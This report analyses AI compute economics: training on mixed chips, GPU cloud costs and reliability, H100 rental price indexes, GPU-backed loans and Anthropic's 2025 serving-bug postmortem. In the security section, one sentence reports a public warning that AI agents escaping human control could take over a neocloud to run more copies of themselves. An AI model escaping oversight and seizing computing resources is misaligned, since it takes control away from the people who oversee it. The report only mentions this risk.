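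Hu and colleagues' design may scale better because it sends data between the two vendors' chips only between groups of layers, where there is relatively little to send, and leaves the heavier communication to each vendor's own library. But their model, with 8 billion weights, was a small fraction of the size of Llama 3 405B, and their cluster was a thousandth of the size of Meta's.

### Training with less waiting

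Another way to mix chips is to make them wait for each other less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a system in which several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model. Each group periodically sends its changes to a central program, which merges them without waiting for late groups. If one group fails, the others keep training.

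The system's main purpose is to improve goodput, the share of chip time that produces useful work. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, each failing once a year on average, a single synchronous group had a goodput of 88 percent, even though it could drop failed chips and continue. Eight loosely connected groups had 98 percent. Meta's H100s were interrupted only about a sixth as often as the simulated chips failed, so the benefit at this size might be smaller in practice. The benefit grows with the size of the cluster. At 2.4 million chips, simulated goodput was 40 percent for the single group and 80 percent for the loosely connected groups.

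The groups don't have to run at the same speed, because the central program gives more weight to those that have processed more text. So in principle, each group could use a different kind of chip. The simulation doesn't test this, since it gives every chip the same speed.

### Reinforcement learning on two kinds of chip

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, is easier to split between different kinds of chip. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating answers is inference, which needs memory bandwidth, while updating the weights is ordinary training, which needs arithmetic speed.

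The two jobs can run on separate groups of chips. One group keeps generating answers with slightly old weights while the other trains the next version, and the developer limits how old the weights may be. The groups exchange finished answers and new weights, so they don't need to combine results at every layer.

*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the savings with two Nvidia GPUs made for China. The H800 does arithmetic quickly. The H20 has roughly 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory and memory bandwidth, and costs about a third as much to rent as the H800. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times as good as the H800 at generating answers, but the H800 was 3.12 times as good as the H20 at updating weights.

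For about the same budget, a developer could rent 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. Yan and colleagues' measured costs for a model with 7 billion weights imply that using each chip for the job it suits better should roughly halve the bill, compared with using H800s for everything. The improvement in their main tests was smaller, at 1.31 to 1.5 times the throughput for the same money. Part of the difference may come from one group of chips sitting idle whenever the other falls behind. *CTRL* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of separate groups and proposes running both jobs on the same GPUs at once.

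Both kinds of chip in Yan and colleagues' experiment run CUDA, so they avoided most of the software problems. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) mixed vendors in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. They updated the weights on Nvidia H800s and generated answers on combinations of H800s, Huawei chips and chips from Iluvatar, another Chinese company.

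Cheaper chips can be good at generating answers because they can offer more memory bandwidth per dollar. In that experiment, all three chips offered similar arithmetic speed per dollar, but Iluvatar's offered more than twice the H800's memory bandwidth per dollar, and Huawei's about 1.7 times. A group of 16 Huawei and 16 Iluvatar chips generated the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s made the system faster but less economical.

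Li and colleagues also report that their method generates answers 48 percent faster than other methods of scheduling work on mixed chips. That comparison doesn't show that a mixed group beats a uniform one.

The three kinds of chip were in separate clusters, joined by a link of only 20 gigabits a second, a twentieth of the speed that a single H100's network link typically has in a training cluster. This would be far too slow for tensor parallelism, but it is enough to send a new set of weights for an 8-billion-weight model in about six seconds, at two bytes per weight. That delay is acceptable when the other chips can keep generating answers in the meantime.

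### A separate run for each kind of chip

The simplest way to use several kinds of chip is to use only one kind in each training run. In the 32-layer example, the fast group working alone would have half the throughput of the all-fast cluster, and the slow group would have 40 percent. Together, they would do 90 percent as much work as the all-fast cluster, which is the most they could do on a shared run even with perfect balance. They would also need no common communication library, and a failure in one run wouldn't stop the other.

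Using the groups separately makes each model take longer to train. The fast group alone would need twice as long as the all-fast cluster, while the 18/14 mixture would need only about an eighth longer. A developer that wants one large model as soon as possible therefore has a reason to combine its chips, but one with many experiments to run and smaller models to train can keep every group busy separately.

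Separate runs work best for companies that own or rent many chips of each kind. Anthropic could use hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips at a single site by the end of 2025, so it didn't need to add GPUs to make a run there large. A company with 5,000 Nvidia GPUs and 5,000 AMD GPUs must either train its largest model on half of its chips or use all of them and deal with the problems of mixing.

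## How does a GPU cloud differ from a general-purpose cloud?

Synchronous training constrains cloud companies as well as developers. A general-purpose cloud mostly rents out ordinary processors (CPUs) and makes money by dividing its servers among many customers and reassigning capacity as demand changes. A customer training a large model takes hundreds of whole servers at once and keeps them busy for weeks, so the cloud company has little capacity to reassign.

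### How a general-purpose cloud stays flexible

Most of the flexibility comes from virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. A server with 64 processor cores can run sixteen virtual machines with four cores each, or a mixture of sizes. A program called a hypervisor keeps them from reading one another's data. A small business that needs two cores doesn't have to pay for 64, and the cloud company can rent the remaining cores to other customers.

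The company can also sell more capacity than it has, because customers are rarely all busy at once. Suppose 100 customers each rent four cores, and each uses them fully a fifth of the time and hardly at all otherwise. They pay for 400 cores, but if their busy periods are independent, 33 or fewer customers are busy at once more than 99.9 percent of the time, so 132 cores are almost always enough. Real customers' busy periods overlap more, since many work the same office hours, so clouds oversell cautiously and mostly on their cheaper machines.

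Live migration makes overselling safer because the company can move virtual machines off an overloaded server. The hypervisor copies a virtual machine's memory to another server while the machine is still running, copies whatever has changed in the meantime, and then pauses the machine briefly to switch over. The customer usually doesn't notice. The company can also use live migration to empty a server that needs repairs.

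A general-purpose cloud can bill by the second because, when a customer shuts down a small virtual machine, its cores return to a large pool and another customer will probably want them soon.

### What a large training job rules out

A large training job uses all eight GPUs in every server it gets, so the cloud has none left to rent to anyone else. The server's CPU cores are often idle, but they are worth little compared with the GPUs. Nvidia's BlueField-3 networking card was originally meant to take over networking work so that CPU clouds could rent out more of their cores. Patel and Nishball advised neoclouds to leave it out, because neocloud customers hardly use the CPUs and many rent the bare server anyway. Dropping the card, halving the ordinary memory and choosing a cheaper CPU reduced the price of an H100 server from $270,000 to $256,400.

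Overselling doesn't work either, because if 100 customers keep their GPUs busy 95 percent of the time, an average of 95 need them at any moment. Good GPU clouds instead sell less capacity than they own. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that experienced providers hold back 2 to 6 percent of their servers to replace ones that fail.

Moving a job is expensive because every chip it uses sits idle until the job restarts. The usual method is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data that training needs, and restart from it on different servers. Restarting takes 10 to 15 minutes. For a job on 4,096 GPUs at $4 an hour each, a 10-minute restart costs about $2,700, even if the operator is replacing only one server and times the move for just after a checkpoint.

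Newer software, such as Clockwork's TorchPass, can avoid the restart by copying the state of a failing server directly to an idle one. Nanos and colleagues found that it worked without slowing training, but they tested it on only eight servers. The customer also has to pay for idle spare servers or interrupt a less important job to free some.

### The cost comparison of 2023

Patel and Nishball's 2023 article compared the monthly cost of a CPU server with that of a server containing eight H100s. Capital costs cover buying and financing the server, and hosting costs cover power, cooling and space in a colocation centre, which rents room to many companies.

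| Monthly cost | CPU server | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $301 | $7,025 |
| Hosting | $220 | $1,871 |
| Total | $521 | $8,896 |
| Capital as a share of the total | 58% | 79% |
| Increase in the total if hosting costs 20% more | 8.4% | 4.2% |

Dividing $8,896 by eight GPUs and the 730 hours in a month gives about $1.52 per GPU-hour. Patel and Nishball put the figure at $1.525 for a rather poor data-centre operator paying 13 percent interest.

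Hyperscalers' data centres use energy more efficiently than colocation centres or GPU clouds' buildings. The standard measure is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a data centre consumes divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were close to the ideal value of 1, while most colocation centres were at 1.4 or worse and even the newest buildings for GPU clouds were at about 1.25. The gap was a serious handicap for a company renting out CPU servers, because hosting made up 42 percent of its costs.

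Hosting costs mattered half as much for a GPU cloud as for a general-purpose cloud. A newcomer whose hosting cost 20 percent more than a rival's paid 4.2 percent more overall, or about six cents per GPU-hour. Even customers with the best deals paid around $2 per GPU-hour, so the newcomer could still make a profit.

Loan terms mattered more. If the $7,025 is the monthly payment on a four-year loan at 13 percent, the loan is for about $262,000, close to the server prices quoted above. Lowering the interest rate to 8 percent would reduce the total monthly cost by 7 percent, as much as cutting the price of hosting by a third. Spreading the payments over eight years would reduce the cost per GPU-hour by 30 percent, to $1.07, but only if customers still wanted the chips after eight years. CoreWeave had been promoting an eight-year lifetime, which Patel and Nishball called "utter nonsense".

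The two analysts also warned that many assumptions in their table were "not representative of the reality of colo today". The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the main conclusion can hold even if the error is large. If hosting a GPU server cost twice as much as in the table, capital would still make up 65 percent of the total.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates give the owner's cost for each GPU-hour, before any profit from renting it out:

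| Chip and date | Owner's cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| H100, December 2023 | $1.52 |
| H100, August 2025 | $1.42 |
| H100, July 2026 | $1.17 |
| GB200, July 2026 | $1.84 |
| GB300, July 2026 | $2.36 |
| Vera Rubin, July 2026 | $3.57 |

The 2025 figure comes from Patel and Nishball, the latest H100 figure from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, and the last three from Ibarra, Shan and Nishball's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026). The H100's cost falls partly because the 2023 figure is for a small cloud with expensive loans and the 2026 figure is for a hyperscaler.

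These estimates don't separate capital from hosting, but a rough check is possible for 2025. A hyperscaler then paid about $31,250 per H100, all-in, which comes to 89 cents an hour over four years or 71 cents over five. Before interest, capital was therefore 50 to 63 percent of the $1.42. It was still the largest cost, although this check can't confirm a share as high as 79 percent.

### Why contracts are long

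A GPU cloud has to repay its loans even when its servers are idle. At the 2023 costs, a company charging $2 an hour had to rent out each GPU about 76 percent of the time to break even, assuming its hosting costs didn't fall when GPUs were idle. A cloud with 2,048 GPUs would fall well below that rate if a customer renting half of them left and wasn't replaced for a few months.

Multi-year contracts protect the cloud from this. One of the largest is a five-year, $17.4 billion deal for Microsoft to rent capacity from Nebius in New Jersey (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, *Nebius*).

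Customers also have a reason to stay. It can take engineers weeks to get a large cluster's network and software working at full speed, and the customer usually pays for the GPUs during that time. A month of preparation takes up about 3 percent of a three-year contract but a third of a three-month one.

Startups often need many GPUs for a short time, which suits neither side of this arrangement. By 2024 some venture capital firms had set up clusters for the companies they invested in. Patel and Nishball describe these firms offering 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods, well below the usual price, in exchange for shares. The firms still risk having idle GPUs, but they can accept that risk because they profit if the startups succeed.

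### Are GPU clouds easier to run?

Patel and Nishball argued in 2023 that GPU clouds were "significantly easier to operate than general purpose clouds from a software perspective". They said a GPU cloud didn't need advanced databases, connections to other companies' services or guarantees that customers sharing a server couldn't interfere with one another, and often didn't need virtual machines. They acknowledged that the hardware had its own difficulties.

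SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings are the most detailed public evidence on this. According to *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, its testers rent clusters and run real jobs on them, read each provider's documentation, and interview customers. They judge providers on ten criteria, including security, storage, networking and reliability. In the first ratings, in March 2025, SemiAnalysis considered CoreWeave the only non-hyperscaler with experience of reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

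*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reports that the GPU cloud market had 323 providers by September 2026. It reviewed 77 of them and gave only 19 a medal. CoreWeave and Nebius were in the top tier, Platinum. Google Cloud had climbed from Bronze to Gold in eighteen months, while Microsoft's Azure dropped to Silver and Crusoe to Bronze.

SemiAnalysis awarded few medals partly because it rates providers against one another and raised its standards for this round. SemiAnalysis also does business with companies it rates. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* says that Nebius commissioned the firm to compare costs in three situations, and Nebius came out cheapest in all of them.

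Still, two neoclouds outrank every hyperscaler, which supports the argument that a large catalogue of software services gives a GPU cloud little advantage. The wide spread in quality among companies with nearly the same hardware suggests that the hardware is hard to run well.

The 2023 argument has held up worst on security. The testers found weaknesses serious enough that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, warned about them publicly in September 2026. He wrote that AI agents that escaped human control could take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

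### What failures cost

Goodput, or useful chip time, puts a price on poor operation. Nanos and colleagues' April 2026 model estimates how much goodput three typical clouds would lose on a training job that occupies 4,096 of a cluster's 5,184 GPUs:

| | Gold-tier neocloud | Hyperscaler | Silver-tier neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average GPU-hours between failures | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Failures per month in the cluster | 149 | 149 | 249 |
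| How the job recovers | Moves to spare GPUs | Reloads from copies in other GPUs' memory | Restarts from a checkpoint |
| Paid time lost | 6.1% | 10.5% | 20.9% |

The losses come from assumptions based on tests and customer interviews, so they aren't measurements of particular clouds. The main part of the formula is simple:

share of time lost = *GPU-hours lost in each failure* ÷ *average GPU-hours between failures*

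In the model, detecting a failure at the gold-tier neocloud takes 15 minutes, and the result implies that resuming takes about five more. Twenty minutes on 4,096 GPUs is 1,365 GPU-hours. Another 64 GPUs are out of use for the 15 minutes it takes to replace the faulty hardware, which adds 16 GPU-hours. Dividing the total of 1,381 GPU-hours by 25,000 gives 5.5 percent, and idle spares add 0.6 percentage points.

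The hyperscaler loses the same 5.5 percent to failures. Its figure is higher only because its modelled recovery software takes up GPU memory and slows training by 5 percent. A customer could choose different software, so the gap is weak evidence of how well hyperscalers run their data centres.

The silver-tier figure, a loss of 20.9 percent, is harder to reconcile with its inputs. It corresponds to the job standing still for 45 minutes after each failure, but Nanos and colleagues assume that a silver-tier provider takes an hour to notice a failure and that the job then takes 15 minutes to restart. By their formula, those two delays alone would bring the loss to about 35 percent. The default settings in SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, which uses the same formula, give 28.4 percent for the silver tier and 13.5 percent for both of the others.

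Whatever the exact numbers, slow recovery causes more of the loss in this model than frequent failures do. With the gold tier's recovery times, the silver-tier neocloud would lose only about 9 percent despite having two-thirds more failures. Customers have some control over recovery time. Amazon says its recovery software reduces an interruption from 15 minutes to under two, and Nanos and colleagues got the same result, though on a cluster of only four servers.

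Lost time is also only part of the total cost. In the model, if every provider charges $4 an hour per GPU, the total cost over three years is 10 percent higher at the hyperscaler and 15 percent higher at the silver-tier neocloud than at the gold-tier neocloud. Most of the hyperscaler's extra 10 percent comes from support fees and a month of paid network tuning, an assumption that many customers might not share.

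The differences almost disappear when jobs are small. On a 2,048-GPU cluster where the average job used 64 GPUs, failures wasted between 0.2 and 1 percent of paid time. For inference on single servers, the two kinds of neocloud differed by less than 1 percent in total cost. A faulty GPU stops only the job running on it, so a company that rents to many small customers can be fairly careless and still give them good value. Running a GPU cloud is much harder when one customer's job fills most of the cluster.

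### What 72-GPU racks add

The newest hardware weakens the 2023 argument that a mediocre data centre is good enough. The GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack together draw 86 kilowatts, compared with 5.6 kilowatts for those in an H100 server. Air can't carry away that much heat from one rack, so the operator has to pipe liquid to the chips. In the 2023 table, a poor building made a GPU server a few percent more expensive to run, but a building without liquid cooling can't take an NVL72 rack until its owner rebuilds part of it.

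The racks also need new management software. Converge Digest reports that CoreWeave had to rework its power, cooling, networking, storage and fleet software before it could offer Vera Rubin. The company wrote one system to control the liquid cooling and another to manage each rack as a unit. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin as a platform that treats "the data center, not a single GPU server, as the unit of compute", whereas a general-purpose cloud may sell a customer two cores of one server.

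A fault can now put more GPUs out of use. Nanos and colleagues count 64 GPUs as lost when part of an NVL72 rack fails, compared with eight when an H100 server fails. This makes little difference to a large training run, because the fault leaves thousands of other GPUs idle anyway. But an inference service with 512 GPUs would lose an eighth of its capacity instead of a sixty-fourth. At the July 2026 costs, the owner loses $257 for each hour a whole Vera Rubin rack is idle and about $9 for each hour an H100 server is idle.

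Operators also had difficulty finding the fault at first. In August 2025, they complained to Patel and Nishball that the tools for diagnosing the GB200's internal copper links were poor. Ibarra and colleagues expect a smoother start for Vera Rubin, since Nvidia has learned from those problems and simplified the design. Their evidence is still limited, because the early performance results came from a pre-production rack that wasn't connected to other racks.

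### Sharing GPUs for inference

Inference allows much of the flexibility that training rules out. Each request takes seconds or minutes and doesn't depend on the others, so when a server fails, the software can send its requests to another one. Nanos and colleagues assumed that a silver-tier neocloud would take eight hours to repair an inference server, which still added only about half a percent to the total cost. They report that inference companies look for unused GPUs at lower-rated clouds around the world and use them successfully.

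Demand for inference also rises and falls, which makes sharing worthwhile. Unused capacity is the biggest problem for a company that offers many models, because it has to keep each one ready even if customers rarely use it. Suppose it offers 100 small models, each with its own GPU and each in use 5 percent of the time. If the GPUs could switch between models instantly, 11 would be enough more than 99 percent of the time. A general-purpose cloud can oversell its cores for the same reason.

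Switching models takes time, however. A model with 14 billion weights fills 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the link between a modern server's ordinary memory and a GPU carries about 64 gigabytes a second. Loading the weights therefore takes nearly half a second even without other delays. Older serving software also had to restart and clear GPU memory for each model.

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at a leading operating systems conference, describes a system Alibaba built to make switching fast enough. Aegaeon can switch models between one token and the next, so a request for a rarely used model doesn't have to wait for someone else's long answer to finish. It decides when a switch is worthwhile by predicting how long each piece of work will take. It also keeps reusable parts of the serving software running and manages the transfer of stored context. Alibaba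 Cloud says these measures cut the overhead of switching by up to 97 percent, to less than a second, and that one GPU can serve up to seven models.

Aegaeon reduced the number of Nvidia H20 GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213 in a test lasting several months on Alibaba's model marketplace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. The 82% figure is correct, but it applies only to the few dozen models in the test, not to Alibaba's whole fleet. Demand on the marketplace also suited sharing unusually well. In the one-hour sample that Xiang and colleagues analysed, a small minority of models attracted most of the requests, so GPUs reserved for the others were mostly idle. A company that serves one popular model around the clock would free far fewer GPUs, because batching already keeps them busy.

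Other researchers are adapting more techniques from general-purpose clouds. *Prism* (2025) shares GPU memory among several models by "ballooning", a method hypervisors use to take back memory from virtual machines that don't need it. *ROSE* (2026) uses an inference service's spare GPU capacity to generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning.

These methods suit models that fit on one GPU or a few. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per weight. A service that spreads such a model's experts over a whole rack can't easily swap that model for another between tokens. The largest models therefore still occupy large blocks of hardware, even for inference.

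Aegaeon also depends on who controls the machines. Alibaba runs the models itself and its customers pay for tokens, so it can decide from moment to moment which GPU does the work. A neocloud that rents out bare servers can't do this, and any savings from sharing go to its customer. To keep those savings, the neocloud would have to sell finished inference, where the competition is different. Creative Strategies' *The AI Cloud Stack* argues that businesses using AI in daily operations care more about security, access control, and having the model close to their data. General-purpose clouds have spent years building these services, which GPU clouds could largely ignore while most of their customers were training models.

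## What is gained when clouds all offer the same chip?

When hundreds of companies rent out the same Nvidia chips, a customer who is unhappy with one company can move to another. Standard chips are also easier to price and to borrow against, and engineers can focus on making one kind of machine work well. How much these advantages are worth, and to whom, has depended mostly on how scarce the chips are.

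### Moving between clouds

A program that runs on H100s at one cloud needs few changes to run on H100s at another, because the kernels, libraries and framework are the same. A cloud that charges too much or repairs its machines slowly therefore risks losing customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that until late 2025, several neoclouds would compete for the same contract and would rather accept a low price than leave GPUs idle.

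Standard chips also let customers recover some of the money they had committed to bad contracts. In the shortage of 2023, clouds pushed startups to commit to H100s for three to five years at more than $4 an hour, usually with at least half paid in advance. Latent Space reports that many of these startups later stopped training their own models and rented their GPUs to others through marketplaces. A startup that paid $4 an hour and got back $2 lost half its money, but it would have lost more on a chip that few other companies' software could use.

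But H100 prices vary more than they would if customers saw all H100s as interchangeable. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports on-demand rates from about $2 to $12 an hour. Narahari was writing for Akash, a marketplace that charges $2.73, but IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) also reports a wide range, from $1.49 to $6.98.

Networking explains some of the difference in price. The cloud company Voltage Park charged more for H100s connected by InfiniBand, which suits large training jobs, than for those on Ethernet. A customer running inference on single servers can ignore the network and take the cheapest offer, but one training a large model has fewer clouds to choose from.

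Moving stored data is a relatively small part of the cost of switching clouds. At five cents per gigabyte, transferring a petabyte of training data out of a cloud would cost $50,000, which is less than a day's rent for 1,024 H100s at $2.35 an hour each. Getting the new cluster to run at full speed can take weeks and costs far more.

Contracts keep customers with the same cloud for longer. Most GPUs are rented on contracts of six months or more, and large neoclouds prefer two or three years, with roughly a quarter of the price paid in advance. If every customer had a three-year contract and the start dates were evenly spread, only about 3 percent of capacity would come up for renewal each month.

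Portable software gives customers bargaining power only if other clouds have chips to rent, so it gave them very little in spring 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early that year, half the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released a newer generation. Clouds could ask for larger advance payments and choose their customers.

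### What an hour on an H100 costs

Analysts can estimate a market price for the H100 because so many companies rent it out. They can't do this in the same way for TPUs, since Google is still the only large cloud that rents them out.

Most contract prices are private, so an index has to combine scattered evidence. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index. Software collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, and counts at most one price per provider each hour. It rejects implausible jumps and fills short gaps with the last good price. It then averages the prices, giving hyperscalers more weight, and corrects the result so that the index doesn't move just because a provider joins or leaves. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also blends in a survey of contract prices.

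The survey covers more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. The table compares the index with the middle half of the surveyed prices for one-year contracts, in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

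People in the industry often say that H100 rents collapsed from $8 to $2 an hour, and Latent Space's account is the best known. Rents started at about $4.70 in 2023, rose above $8, and fell to about $2.85 at the start of 2024. By August 2024, customers could get H100s at auction for $1 to $2.

But the $8 was what desperate founders paid at the peak, and the $1 to $2 was for rentals of days to weeks. The typical price of a one-year contract fell by only about a third between late 2023 and late 2024. A cloud that had rented out its chips on long contracts was in much less trouble than the headline suggested.

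The two measures also diverge on the shortage of 2026. The price of one-year contracts rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, while the composite index barely moved. Clouds seldom change their posted prices for on-demand rental, so the first sign of a shortage is that the chips sell out. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February, so nobody could rent them at the listed price.

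By late 2026, renting an H100 cost a little under $3 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 on 16 October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85.

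The second report also put the H200 at $6.88, up almost 15 percent in one week. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so it is surprising that it rents for more than twice as much. The gap may reflect how valuable memory has become. But a price index needs enough deals to be reliable, even for a standard chip, and there may be too few H200 rentals.

Traders want to use these indexes for futures, contracts that pay out according to a later price. In *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Dina (2026) reported in August that the exchange operator CME planned futures on H100 and B200 rents. Suppose a startup will need 1,000 H100s for a month next spring, or 730,000 GPU-hours, and buys futures for those hours at $2.95 an hour. If the index rises to $3.50, the startup gains about $400,000 on the futures, which offsets the higher rent.

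This protection works only if the startup's own rent follows the index. In March 2026, a futures contract on an index based mostly on posted prices would have paid almost nothing to a company that couldn't find any H100s.

### GPUs as collateral

If a borrower stops paying, a lender who accepted GPUs as collateral can take them and sell them or rent them out, which should be easier when hundreds of companies already know how to use the chip. In an early example, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 from a group led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, with its Nvidia chips as collateral.

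Loans to AI developers can work the same way. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI from June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent out the 200,000 GPUs until they recover their money.

McNulty doubts that lenders would want to do this. About 9 percent of data-centre GPUs fail each year, and a cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the people who know its quirks have stayed. A lender can look up the rent for an H100 but can't easily tell how much of that rent a particular cluster would earn.

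Uniformity creates a more serious weakness, because if rents for a chip fall, every loan backed by that chip becomes riskier at the same time. Suppose a company borrows $25,000 against an H100 that cost $31,250, including its share of the server and network, and repays the loan evenly over four years. After one year it still owes $18,750.

At a rent of $2 an hour and hosting costs of 32 cents, the GPU would earn about $44,000 over the other three years if it were never idle. At $1 an hour it would earn less than $18,000, which wouldn't cover the debt even before interest. Halving the rent cuts earnings by 60 percent because hosting costs stay the same.

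Lending to ten neoclouds instead of one doesn't reduce risk much if all ten own H100s. They would get into difficulty together, and the lenders would have to sell or rent out the same chips at the same time.

Blackwell GPUs arrived in large numbers in 2025, and H100 rents started rising that winter. Many people had expected the new generation to push those rents down, because it made each unit of computing much cheaper. Some customers signed new H100 contracts that last into 2028.

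Ornn, which sells GPU price data, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for open models can keep older GPUs in use, which would help explain why they have kept their value. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. The argument fits what happened in 2026, but that year's shortage would have kept rents up for almost any working chip.

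Tunguz, an investor, reads the market differently, taking the growing price gap between new and old chips as a sign that older chips were losing value. A B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than an H200 in November 2025, but $1.80 more by April 2026. Older chips did lose value relative to newer ones, but a lender needs the old chip's rent to cover the loan, so a growing gap is harmless if both rents are rising.

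The fall in H100 rents in 2024 is a better warning for lenders. Rents dropped before Blackwell was widely available, because delayed shipments arrived, startups gave up on training their own models, and companies with unused contracts undercut the clouds. A surplus of H100s can therefore reduce the value of every H100 at once, even without a new generation of chips.

Lenders seem to rely more on the customer than on the chip. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt costs about 7 percent interest, because most of the customers with signed contracts have top credit ratings. Investors wanted 15 to 16 percent on CoreWeave's plain bonds, which don't have that backing. A five-year contract with a creditworthy customer protects the lender even if the market rent falls, as long as the cloud keeps its machines running.

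Nvidia has been trying to persuade lenders to trust its hardware more. In August 2026 it announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms that it hoped would raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported in October that banks and investors seemed to value the chips less than Nvidia did.

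### One kind of machine to tune and test

When many clouds run the same chip, one improvement helps all of them. Customers of any cloud with H100s could use the 2024 software updates that made training on those chips much faster. A company that uses several kinds of chip has to find such improvements for each one, and faults can go unnoticed in more places.

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. For several weeks in 2025, some users got worse answers than they should have. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults that overlapped.

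| Fault | Requests affected | Time from release to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days (5 August to 4 September) |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no percentage published | 8 days (25 August to 2 September) |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no percentage published | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, up to 18 for Opus 3 |

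The first fault was a routing error unrelated to the kind of chip, so a company with only H100s could have made it too. Anthropic was preparing servers for prompts of up to a million tokens, and some ordinary requests went to them by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

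The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. This fault is harder to classify because the setting was specific to TPUs, but engineers can misconfigure any machine, and a mixed fleet has more settings to get wrong.

The third fault depended much more on the hardware. To write each token, the software picks at random from the most probable candidates. The probabilities are spread over many TPUs, so finding the highest ones takes coordination, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. They added a workaround.

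In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in Google's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPU. With certain batch sizes, the approximate method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

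A company that used only Nvidia GPUs would have avoided this bug, but one that used only TPUs would have had it too, possibly across all of its traffic. The bug is therefore better evidence of the risk of relying on Google's compiler than of the drawbacks of mixing chips. Nvidia's software also has bugs, although more outside users are likely to run into them first.

The variety of chips did make the faults harder to find. Anthropic wrote that "each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Its engineers also have to check every infrastructure change on all three platforms. But other causes of the delay in finding the faults would have existed on a uniform fleet. Anthropic's tests missed the drop in quality, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

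The incident suggests that running several platforms causes real but moderate problems for a company of Anthropic's size. One of the three faults would not have occurred on an all-Nvidia fleet, and another might have taken a different form. But Anthropic has since committed far more money to TPUs. A small company would have more difficulty because it would have fewer engineers to divide between platforms.

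### Who keeps the savings

Cloud customers gained most when GPUs were plentiful. In October 2025, a typical one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour, only about 28 cents more than Patel and Nishball's August estimate of the owner's cost. Dozens of clouds were selling nearly the same thing, and customers got most of the benefit.

A year later, much of the saving had gone to the chips' owners. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour and cost a hyperscaler about $1.17. Even if a neocloud's cost was 30 cents higher, its hourly profit could be more than four times what it was in 2025. The owners who benefited most had many H100s on short contracts, which they could soon renew at the new price. An AI developer that had fixed a low rent for five years kept the saving.

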